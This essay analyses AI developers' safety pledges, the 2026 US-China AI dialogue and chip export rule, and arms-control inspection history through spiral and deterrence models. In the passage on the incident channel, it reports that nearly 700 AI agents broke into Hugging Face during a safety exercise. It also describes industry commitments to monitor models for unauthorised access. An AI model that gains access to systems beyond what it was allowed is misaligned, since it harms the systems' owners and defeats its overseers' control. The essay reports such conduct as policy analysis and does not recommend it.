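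These terms are a real burden, especially for a company whose practices are worse than it claims, so they are better evidence than a promise to be careful. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, that it has close social ties to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The essay appeared before Anthropic announced the terms, and METR's right to publish answers part of the criticism, because everyone would at least know if Anthropic ended the arrangement after an unfavourable report. But Anthropic chose METR, and METR cannot make the company change anything. METR can also judge whether Anthropic follows its own rules better than it can judge what Anthropic would do with a large lead over its competitors.

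Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would adopt evaluators with similar access. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he called pacing a major subject of discussion inside OpenAI. His promise was less informative than Anthropic's first step, because once a rival had made the offer, refusing would have looked bad whatever OpenAI's intentions. This is Haynes and Yoder's tradeoff applied to companies. The Reuters report suggests that OpenAI had at least been negotiating with reviewers by October, but it is unclear whether any of them now have the access Altman promised. OpenAI's intentions would be easier to judge from the terms on publication than from the promise.

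Elon Musk of xAI replied, "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Amodei's essay also links to the public letter *Pacing the Frontier*. A company that signs a letter risks little beyond some embarrassment if it later races ahead, and signing does not put anything into effect. Public support of this kind can show developers that they would not be alone if they slowed down, but it does little to show which of them would do so.

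Anthropic has accepted inspection unilaterally, but it offers to slow down, which would be more expensive, only if other developers do too. Amodei wants developers in democratic countries to agree on limits, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent it, and argues that coordination would gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. A security-seeking company in an assurance game would make the same offer, but so might a leading company that wanted to preserve its position.

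### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to other systems, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator would assess the same controls, and an independent board committee would oversee them all, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

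The measures in the White House AI accord do not depend on what competitors do, unlike the stronger safeguards in Anthropic's policy. The accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits the companies to the measures "regardless of whether this is required". But the accord creates no legal duty, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. The companies have to pay for staff and audits, but each can choose an auditor it expects to be agreeable.

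Little of this was due by early December. After a meeting at the White House on 3 December, the administration said that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Anthropic already had evaluators at work, so it had less to do to meet the hiring requirement than a company without any.

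The signatures reveal very little about intent, because companies with different approaches to safety all signed. The deadlines could be more useful, because a company that misses a date its competitors meet will have to explain why. The published scope of each audit will also show how much the company was willing to let an outsider see.

### Whether the pledges serve the companies

Sceptics think these pledges help the companies compete or keep regulators away. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes reactions to Amodei's essay ranging from calling it a marketing ploy before Anthropic's stock market listing to demanding that AI development stop entirely. Anthropic has confidentially filed draft listing documents, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Gyges wrote that presenting METR as a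 meaningful check looked like an attempt to evade oversight.

The suspicion about regulation fits the accord quite well. Trump has resisted new AI safety rules, and he said when he signed the accord that the companies should police themselves. A company that wanted to avoid a law had good reason to join him. The companies can reply that the text allows the measures to become law later. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta defended the accord as a significant step that should give people more confidence in the technology.

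The explanation that Anthropic is trying to prevent regulation fits its wider conduct less well. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing by outside experts and for a government agency with the power to block dangerous models, as The Decoder reported. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require embedded evaluators and limit how far AI systems could speed up their own development. A company trying to prevent regulation would be unlikely to ask for so much of it, though it might still want rules that a large company can afford and a small one cannot. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation for its own benefit. Outsiders assessing that charge would need to know which proposed rules would cost Anthropic more than they would cost its competitors, and whether Anthropic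 supports those rules.

Amodei does not deny that safety helps Anthropic compete. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which good practices attract staff and customers until other companies copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

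If the strategy works, it weakens safety practices as signals, because the more recruits and customers reward a practice, the more reason an exploitative company has to adopt it. Strict reciprocity similarly gives a hostile government a reason to cooperate. Recruits face a similar incentive. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) raises the worry that candidates praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which gives other companies a false idea of its importance. The essay also objects that Anthropic encourages its competitors to race by racing to build superintelligence itself in order to lead on safety.

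A classifier that blocks help with biological weapons protects people whether its developer installed it out of conscience or to win customers. Motives matter more for a promise to slow down, because the rewards for breaking it may grow faster than the rewards for keeping it. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that a declaration can signal ethical intent only if it reliably accompanies ethical behaviour. Developers have so far had little chance to establish such a record on pacing. Anthropic would give better evidence of its intent if it kept METR's access and publishing rights after a damaging report, particularly if OpenAI had by then settled for weaker terms.

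## When protective measures look hostile: the United States and China

Tit-for-tat works only if each side can tell when the other has defected. Governments often can't, because a step that protects one state may make another less secure, a problem known as the security dilemma. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to American AI chips in foreign data centres. The department justified the rule on national security grounds, while the Chinese foreign ministry called it economic coercion. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and talked about AI safety.

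Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, because a state that waits may lose, and when preparations for attack and defence look alike. A border fortress threatens nobody on the other side, but a tank can defend one country or invade another. AI chips are more like the tank, because the same chips can run a model that finds software weaknesses so that its owner can repair them, or one that uses those weaknesses to break into a rival's power grid.

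The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Chinese models were behind AI-based attacks and that the best American defence was for the country's labs "to continue at the frontier" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). If he is right, a United States that only wanted to protect itself would build the same systems as one that wanted to dominate China.

### Two accounts of escalation

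Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* contrasts the spiral and deterrence models of how rivalries escalate. In the spiral model, both states seek security, but one arms out of fear and the other arms in response. The first knows it meant no harm, so it concludes its rival must be aggressive. Threats make a frightened state more dangerous, while reassurance can calm it. The usual example is Europe before 1914.

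In the deterrence model, one state is exploitative and keeps testing whether others will stop it. Concessions persuade it that the others won't, so only firmness works. For example, Britain and France let Germany take the Sudetenland in September 1938, and German troops occupied Prague in March 1939.

The two models imply opposite policies, and governments find it hard to learn from experience which one applies. In October 1950, American troops in Korea crossed into the north and advanced towards the Chinese border, although Beijing had warned through India's ambassador that it would intervene. When Chinese troops attacked, many American officials saw proof of communist aggression. Secretary of State Dean Acheson did not think the Chinese could seriously have believed they were in danger. But a government that felt threatened by a hostile army near its border might also have attacked, and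 historians still disagree about how far fear or revolutionary ambition drove Mao.

A rival's response to a concession is just as ambiguous. A rival that responds with a new demand may have lost respect for the government that made the concession, or the concession may have left the rival's fears unaddressed. If a rival stays quiet after a threat, the threat may have deterred it, or the rival may never have planned to act. The table shows where the two kinds of rival should behave differently.

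| Situation | Security-seeking rival that feels threatened | Exploitative rival |
|---|---|---|
| New pressure | Retaliates or arms itself | Retaliates or arms itself, unless the pressure deters it |
| A concession that removes a specific threat | Drops the precautions it took against that threat | Keeps them and looks for further gains |
| A period without pressure | Mostly leaves others alone | Tries to gain at others' expense |
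| An offer of protection that brings no advantage | Usually accepts | Sees little value in it |

If security-seeking and exploitative rivals are equally likely to answer pressure with hostility, the response does not show a government which kind it faces. Suppose the government instead lifts a restriction when it is 60 percent sure that its rival is security-seeking, and that 20 percent of security-seeking rivals and 70 percent of exploitative ones would take advantage. The government should then become 80 percent sure that its rival is security-seeking if the rival does not take advantage, and only 30 percent sure if it does.

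A government that only applies pressure may therefore learn very little about its rival's motives, however long it continues. Testing a rival with a concession is dangerous if the rival is exploitative, so Kydd's advice to begin with a small step matters here. A rival can also be both fearful and exploitative. China might fear American domination and still want to dominate its own region, so its response to a concession on chips might be weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

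### How public demands reduce the room for agreement

Leaders can also escalate a dispute by making demands in public, because they then lose support if they back down. Suppose one government needs at least four inspections a year and another can tolerate up to seven. Any number from four to seven would satisfy both. The first leader then promises voters eight, and would now lose too much support by accepting fewer than six. The second vows to allow no more than three, and can now accept five at most. No number now suits both, although neither country's security needs have changed.

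This is the audience cost that makes a threat believable, but here it constrains both sides. A leader who sees the other's public commitment in time can still adjust, but if both commit before seeing the other's commitment, neither can back down without a penalty.

Leaders can avoid retreating in public by making concessions privately. To end the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey and insisted that the Soviet Union not reveal the promise. But because Americans did not know about the concession, many concluded that firmness alone had won, and the crisis seemed to support the deterrence model more strongly than it should have.

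### From Geneva to the Washington summit

The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. China Daily's *Consensus reached on key issues* (2026) describes an exchange of views on technological risks and global governance. At the time, however, the White House said the American side had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, while Beijing said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI, so chips have been part of these talks from the beginning.

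In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in their written accounts of the meeting, so each could quote the text if the other changed its policy, but the statement provided no way to check compliance. Either government could have made it whatever its plans were, so it revealed little about their intentions.

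The two countries next agreed to talk in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng then discussed AI in New York in September, under the arrangement the two countries use for trade negotiations. This was practical because both men had authority and met regularly. It also placed AI safety in the same talks as tariffs and close to those on export controls, so either side could easily trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another.

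Xi's state visit to Washington followed that week. On the visit's last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Beijing confirmed both the next day.

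ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The Chinese text used "AI". The name matters little, but the episode is a reason to be cautious when only one government announces an agreement.

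Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists AI as one of eight outcomes in the Chinese account. The two militaries separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in the summit, but thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

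Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. The Straits Times reported that Trump was also reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

### An alert channel without a threshold

Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. American experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down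 a hospital.

The difference between Triolo's and Chan's thresholds would have mattered in July, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the American AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Triolo's would probably have required Washington to warn Beijing, but Chan's might not have, because no hospital closed and the damage was hard to value. If Washington had stayed silent, Beijing could not have known whether Washington was hiding the incident or thought it too minor to report.

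Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Governments have much more in common on accidents. A government that has launched an attack will not report it, and one that has suffered an attack may not want to reveal what it knows about the attacker. If one channel covers both, a sincere warning about an accident could look like a cover story for an attack. Neither the United States nor China has published rules for telling accidents from attacks.

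Bessent described a wider agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstanding, but warned that the countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences and that their interests would not always coincide. The new chip rule followed six days later.

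### The chip rule of 16 November

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies responded by renting computing power abroad, particularly in Southeast Asia. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that rented computing power could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

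The new rule requires a licence when a supplier knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that this requirement applies worldwide and can cover chips already in place if a data centre changes how it uses them. Suppliers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because Washington thinks the risk of diversion to China is high there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from that requirement but have to report their shipments.

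The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H200s. Meta used about 16,000 chips of similar speed to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule would stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reported that the bureau also wanted to keep sensitive computing power from uses that threaten national security, while promoting American technology for legitimate commerce. These aims differ from the accident prevention and human control that Bessent had described six days earlier.

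The rule fits its stated purpose reasonably well. It requires licences rather than banning all rentals, and it exempts some of the systems that online shops and social media use to make recommendations. The low limit may be a precaution against evasion, since a higher one would make it easier for a company to split a large training run among several unconnected data centres. It could look excessive, though, because it catches customers far too small to train a leading model.

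Beijing had more reason to worry about who wrote the text. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) attributes it to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the AI dialogue with He. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States was using friendly talks to buy time while holding China back. It is equally possible that Bessent thought the two policies were compatible, and he had at least warned publicly that competition would continue.

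### What Trump said about the timing

The rule's release just before a summit made it look like deliberate pressure. But on the day it appeared, Trump told reporters that it was unwise to insult China shortly before a visit, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, an AI-assisted compilation of other outlets' reports. He was answering a question about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing. He may not have seen the rule as an insult, or he may have preferred to wait and officials went ahead anyway.

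Domestic events offer another explanation. The Commerce Department faced criticism over reports that Nvidia chips had illegally reached China, and Bessent had publicly complained about the department's delays. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had been the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls, resigned earlier in November, and the Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that Beijing had expected tougher controls since then. Some of the analysts in the HeadTopics compilation saw a struggle between factions in Washington more than a confrontation with China.

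If so, the timing shows little about American intentions towards China, but it does give some indication of how reliably the administration can match its actions to its promises. A rival needs to know both. A president who sincerely wants calm cannot offer much reassurance if his departments act against it, and a foreign government may mistake poor coordination for deliberate policy.

Trump also told Fox News that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. This fits better with wanting to keep a lead than with believing the chips are inherently too dangerous for China to have, but it does not show what he would do with the lead.

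### How Beijing answered

On 17 November, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and interfering in China's trade with other countries. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes his complaint that the rule ran counter to understandings between the two sides. The commerce ministry likewise said the rule ran counter to the presidents' consensus. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the ministry asked for consultation and threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted.

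The published outcomes of the September summit do not include a promise to leave chip controls unchanged. The outcome most closely related to the new rule is an extension of the arrangements that the two countries reached in Kuala Lumpur in 2025, under which Washington suspended export restrictions on companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. The new rule does not restore those restrictions, but it also applies to companies based on who owns them, since it covers the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Beijing can argue that the rule violates the spirit of "respect, fairness and reciprocity" in the September text, but it would need evidence of an unpublished promise to show that Washington had broken its word.

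The ministry named no countermeasure and set no deadline, so Beijing could wait without visibly backing down. Washington could also change the rule without admitting that it had yielded to a threat, because the rule was interim and open for comment until 19 January 2027.

### What controls do to incentives on each side

The shared payoffs help explain why chip controls can make restraint both easier and harder. Suppose the controls slow China down, so that racing against a restrained rival is worth 2 to China instead of 3, and a mutual race is worth 1.5 instead of 2. If China is security-seeking, its trust threshold falls from 67 percent to 43 percent because it has less to gain from racing. If its trust in the United States stays at 60 percent, it will now accept a mutual limit that it would have refused before the controls.

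But the rule may also lower that trust. If trust falls from 60 percent to 40, China still races, and the rule has slowed China without bringing an agreement closer. Predicting the result requires considering both the change in payoffs, the focus of the deterrence model, and the change in trust, the focus of the spiral model.

America's incentives change as well. If a wider lead raises America's payoff for racing against a restrained China from 3 to 3.5, its threshold rises from 67 percent to 80 percent. Controls can therefore make the weaker side more willing to accept a limit and the stronger side less willing to offer one. A lead may reduce Washington's interest in a bargain, even if it improves Washington's bargaining position as American advocates of controls say it would.

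### Checking the "minimum guardrails"

After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. At the White House the next day, he spoke of "joint guardrails". Fox News quoted him as saying that both leaders wanted moderate regulations for safety.

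The Chinese account is much less specific. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not describe this as an agreement on guardrails. According to HeadTopics, the White House had not published an account when the first reports appeared. The evidence for minimum guardrails is therefore Trump's description of a conversation, which does not identify any measures.

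Trump's other remarks that day make it harder to know what he would accept. In his speech to the summit, he opposed strong regulation to control AI and said, "I won't allow that." He had also told Fox that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Moderate safety rules could be consistent with all these statements, but he would find it difficult to defend a binding limit on training after making them. Xi's public demand for human control would embarrass him less, because it is vague enough to fit almost any agreement.

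Bessent's report of an understanding on military AI also leaves its scope unclear. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Later in the interview, he said that no major military operation should be launched without a human. A drone that selected its own targets in a battle already under way would break the first version but probably not the last. Frudd notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, so the choice between these versions could decide how much of the command's work is allowed.

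Both governments put the Lima statement in writing, though it covered only nuclear weapons. Neither has done so for the Shenzhen understanding, which may cover far more. The table compares the public record on the two as of early December 2026.

| Subject | What the two governments have said | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Both announced regular talks in September | Published results of the round due in November |
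| Incident alerts | Both agreed to establish a channel | A threshold, required details and a common reporting system |
| Testing before release | Bessent expected an exchange of methods | A Chinese commitment or joint tests |
| Nuclear weapons | Both affirmed human control in 2024 | A way of checking |
| Other military decisions | Bessent reported an understanding | An agreed text and definition of "major" |
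| Limits on AI development | Trump mentioned undefined guardrails and Xi called for human control | Any agreed limit |

### Which demands go beyond safety

If Washington wanted only to learn of accidents and keep humans in control, China could satisfy it without giving up access to American chips. The chip rule is meant to slow the development of systems that Washington believes China could use for cyberattacks or war. A country can want both safety and this slowdown, so the rule does not show that American interest in safety is insincere.

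The demand that America "must stay ahead" goes further than asking China to accept tests or send alerts. Bessent defended it as protection against dangerous Chinese models, and a government that feared those models might feel safe only with a lead. But China could satisfy the demand only by agreeing to stay behind permanently, however far the United States had already advanced. China has the same reason to fear an American lead as America has to fear a Chinese one.

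China also wants more chips than its stated safety needs require. Chinese companies don't need to rent thousands of Nvidia processors for an alert channel to work. Beijing may want them for profit, for military strength or because it fears that an agreement between unequal powers would leave it at America's mercy. That fear is about China's security, but not about preventing AI accidents. More computing power would serve all three aims equally well.

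In its recent public statements, however, Beijing has not made safety cooperation conditional on chips. It agreed to the alert channel in September while earlier controls were in force. In November its ministries complained about the new rule as a trade issue, and the Chinese account of Shenzhen called for cooperation on AI safety without mentioning chips. This is modest evidence that Beijing sees some value in alerts for their own sake. The evidence would be stronger if taking part in the channel required China to reveal something embarrassing or damaging.

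Washington could learn more about Beijing's aims by offering computing power for a narrow safety purpose. It might license foreign data centres to rent chips to Chinese institutes for joint safety tests, with Americans present and the results open to both governments. Beijing could still refuse because it distrusted the American staff or disliked the conditions. If it accepted the tests but also demanded unrestricted access to the chips, Washington would know that safety was only part of what Beijing wanted. Beijing could likewise learn about Washington's aims from whether it made the offer.

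### American, Chinese and outside readings

American analysts mostly expected little from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations could support. He thought cooperation was harder because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic first goal was a conversation about risks and what each country could do within its own system. VOA reported that Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council agreed with the reported understanding on military AI but wanted clearly defined limits, because commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's advice.

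Chinese scholars who spoke to Global Times gave more weight to carrying out what the presidents had already agreed. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University thought Trump's commitment to stable relations had survived his party's losses in the midterm elections. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization said Washington needed to take concrete steps to deal with the friction it had caused. His remedy follows the spiral model, in which the side that applied pressure can calm the other by easing it. An American official who accepted the deterrence model would worry that easing the rule would teach Beijing to threaten countermeasures again. Global Times is a state newspaper, so its choice of scholars is also evidence of the message Beijing wanted to send.

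Observers elsewhere mostly saw caution in Beijing's response. James Chen of Tamkang University in Taiwan thought Beijing had prepared for the worst but would rather keep a low profile and wait for Washington's next move. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit said Beijing still regarded Trump as a check on harder-line Americans, though its patience had limits. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) cites George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, as saying that agricultural trade was easier to advance than AI or export controls, and that early results in agriculture could build trust. That might help the leaders deal with each other, but a promise to buy soybeans provides little evidence of how a government would act with powerful AI.

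China's restraint after the chip rule fits both models. In the spiral model, a security-seeking China may have held back because friendly conduct at the summit partly offset the threat. In the deterrence model, an exploitative China may have held back because it still needed American chips and trade. China's weak demand for the H200, which it can buy under licence, also fits both models. Bessent attributed the small number of orders to China's efforts to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A country would make such efforts whether it feared being cut off or planned to overtake the United States.

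Better evidence may come from how Washington applies the rule. Existing data centres that serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences. Approving ordinary commercial work while refusing customers with military links would fit the stated concern about national security better than refusing nearly everyone. Beijing could provide evidence of its own by promptly and accurately warning Washington of an AI accident while the chip dispute continued. A government that valued the channel only as a bargaining tool would be tempted to withhold that warning until Washington gave way.

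## Asking for inspection

Washington and Beijing have announced nothing that would let either country's inspectors into the other's data centres. A limit on training runs would probably require such inspections, but a suspicious government can easily read a request for them as an attempt to catch cheating, to choose targets, or both. Inspectors who count chips at a military site also see its guards, its power supply and nearby buildings.

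### Why arms control is rare

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this double use explains many failures to limit weapons. An arms race wastes money that two rivals could save by agreeing on the outcome the race would produce anyway. The usual explanation for why they don't agree is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can prove it is complying by letting the other side inspect. With enough access, inspectors would catch cheating at once, and the rivals would not need to trust each other. Coe and Vaynman therefore ask why states refuse access.

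In their model, one state may arm in secret, and another may respond by attacking or by arming too. If the secret effort succeeds, the armed state can demand better terms in every later dispute. Under an agreement, the second state offers better terms in return for restraint and withdraws them if it catches the first cheating. The agreement must make detection likely enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement). It must also keep inspectors from learning so much that their own government would rather attack or arm than keep its word (the security requirement).

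The shared payoffs give a rough threshold for each requirement. An exploitative party gets 2.5 for keeping a limit and 3 for racing in secret, but only 2 if inspectors catch it and the other side races too. If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating is worth 3 − *d*, so the party keeps the limit when *d* is above 50 percent. A security-seeking inspecting party gets 4 for mutual restraint and 3 for racing alone, so it too would do better to break the limit if its inspectors learn secrets that add more than 1 to the value of racing alone.

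Suppose the inspecting party gains secrets worth 0.15 for every 10 percentage points of detection. It is then safe to deal with until detection reaches 67 percent. Cheating is deterred at 50 percent, so any level between 50 and 67 percent supports an agreement. If the secrets are worth 0.3 per 10 points, the inspecting party stops being safe to deal with at 33 percent, before detection is high enough to deter cheating, and no level of inspection works.

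Coe and Vaynman find that without this tradeoff, two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, and would never need perfect monitoring. In the example, if racing alone were worth 10 to the exploitative party, the chance of detection would have to exceed 94 percent, which is demanding but short of certainty.

### Palaces, warships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman's first case is Iraq, which had no weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded in 2003 and had suspended its programmes by 1996. It had nevertheless obstructed UN inspectors for years. Drawing on Gregory Koblentz's work, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect himself. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors had good reason to search his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work,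 but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security.

Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Some intelligence analysts pointed out that Iraq's fear for the regime's survival could also explain it, but their view did not prevail. Under either explanation, Iraq would resist most strongly at the palaces, so the resistance there did little to show which was right.

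Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, where spies and journalists could watch, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. France insisted on inspections for any limit on land or air forces. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would discover how far its military stocks had fallen. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which was relying on a British promise to help defend it against Germany.

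Cold War negotiators found a way to reduce this exposure. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for what became the INF Treaty. American officials later realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the most sensitive American factories. A later proposal limited access to one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders decided that their generals' objections were more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting military strength. Wheeler and colleagues see Moscow's acceptance of inspection as an act of trust, but on this account it required less trust than the original proposal would have.

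### Other reasons to refuse

One objection is that these cases are limited as evidence. Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure includes all spending in the races where the tradeoff arose, and other obstacles may have been responsible for much of it. They also argue that sufficiently intrusive inspections could have settled the question of Iraq's weapons, since American-led investigators did so at modest cost after the invasion. But those investigators worked in an occupied country whose ruler had fallen, and a government that still controls its police and archives can hide far more.

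States may also want more from arms control than an end to wasteful arming. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) argues that they pursue advantage as well as disarmament and stability, and that successful agreements have served several purposes at once. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state seeking superiority should still want it at the lowest cost. But their model assumes that both sides know how a race or a war would turn out. If each expects to win, no terms will satisfy both, however good the inspections are.

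Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia do not want stability as the United States defines it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, hostile aims do not rule out an agreement if monitoring is good enough. Such aims could still make inspection more dangerous, since a government that wants to dominate others has more use for their secrets. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* says that rivals have to be open to a deal in principle before the design of inspections matters. A government with no interest in a limit on AI training will find fault with any inspection clause.

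### Twenty inspections or three

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958. Countries could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but a small underground test might look like an earthquake. Kennedy wrote in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* that automatic seismic stations would help but would leave doubt about the cause of some tremors, so inspectors would have to visit a modest number of sites. The two sides disputed that number for years.

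| Date | Yearly inspections the West wanted | Yearly inspections Moscow would accept |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |

When Moscow withdrew its offer in 1961, it complained that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to a chronology in TIME. Moscow again offered two or three inspections in December 1962, when Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had said two to four might be enough. Kennedy answered in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. In the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963), Dean denied ever having offered three.

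Dean may not have been the only source of the confusion. The Soviet official Zhukov told Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, that Kennedy's science adviser had also spoken of two or three inspections. According to Secretary of State Dean Rusk's *Memorandum of Conversation* with Cousins, Zhukov said Soviet leaders believed their offer fully met American requirements and felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy rejected it. Wittner's *Looking Back* adds that Khrushchev had already persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to accept two or three.

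Moscow therefore saw the demand for eight to ten inspections as well beyond what it thought the Americans had said they needed. Washington saw the same figure as a large concession and expected one in return. Kennedy told Khrushchev he had hoped for "an equivalent motion" from the Soviet side. In April 1963 Khrushchev told Cousins he accepted it had been an honest misunderstanding, but by then the talks had lost months.

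The two sides also disagreed about what the number of visits was for. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev in April that the gap reflected "two different lines of reasoning" (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, 1963). The West wanted enough visits to investigate suspicious tremors. Khrushchev had written in January that inspection was unnecessary and that he was allowing two or three visits only to reach agreement. To him the number was a political concession, so seismological arguments for a higher one did not address his reason for offering it.

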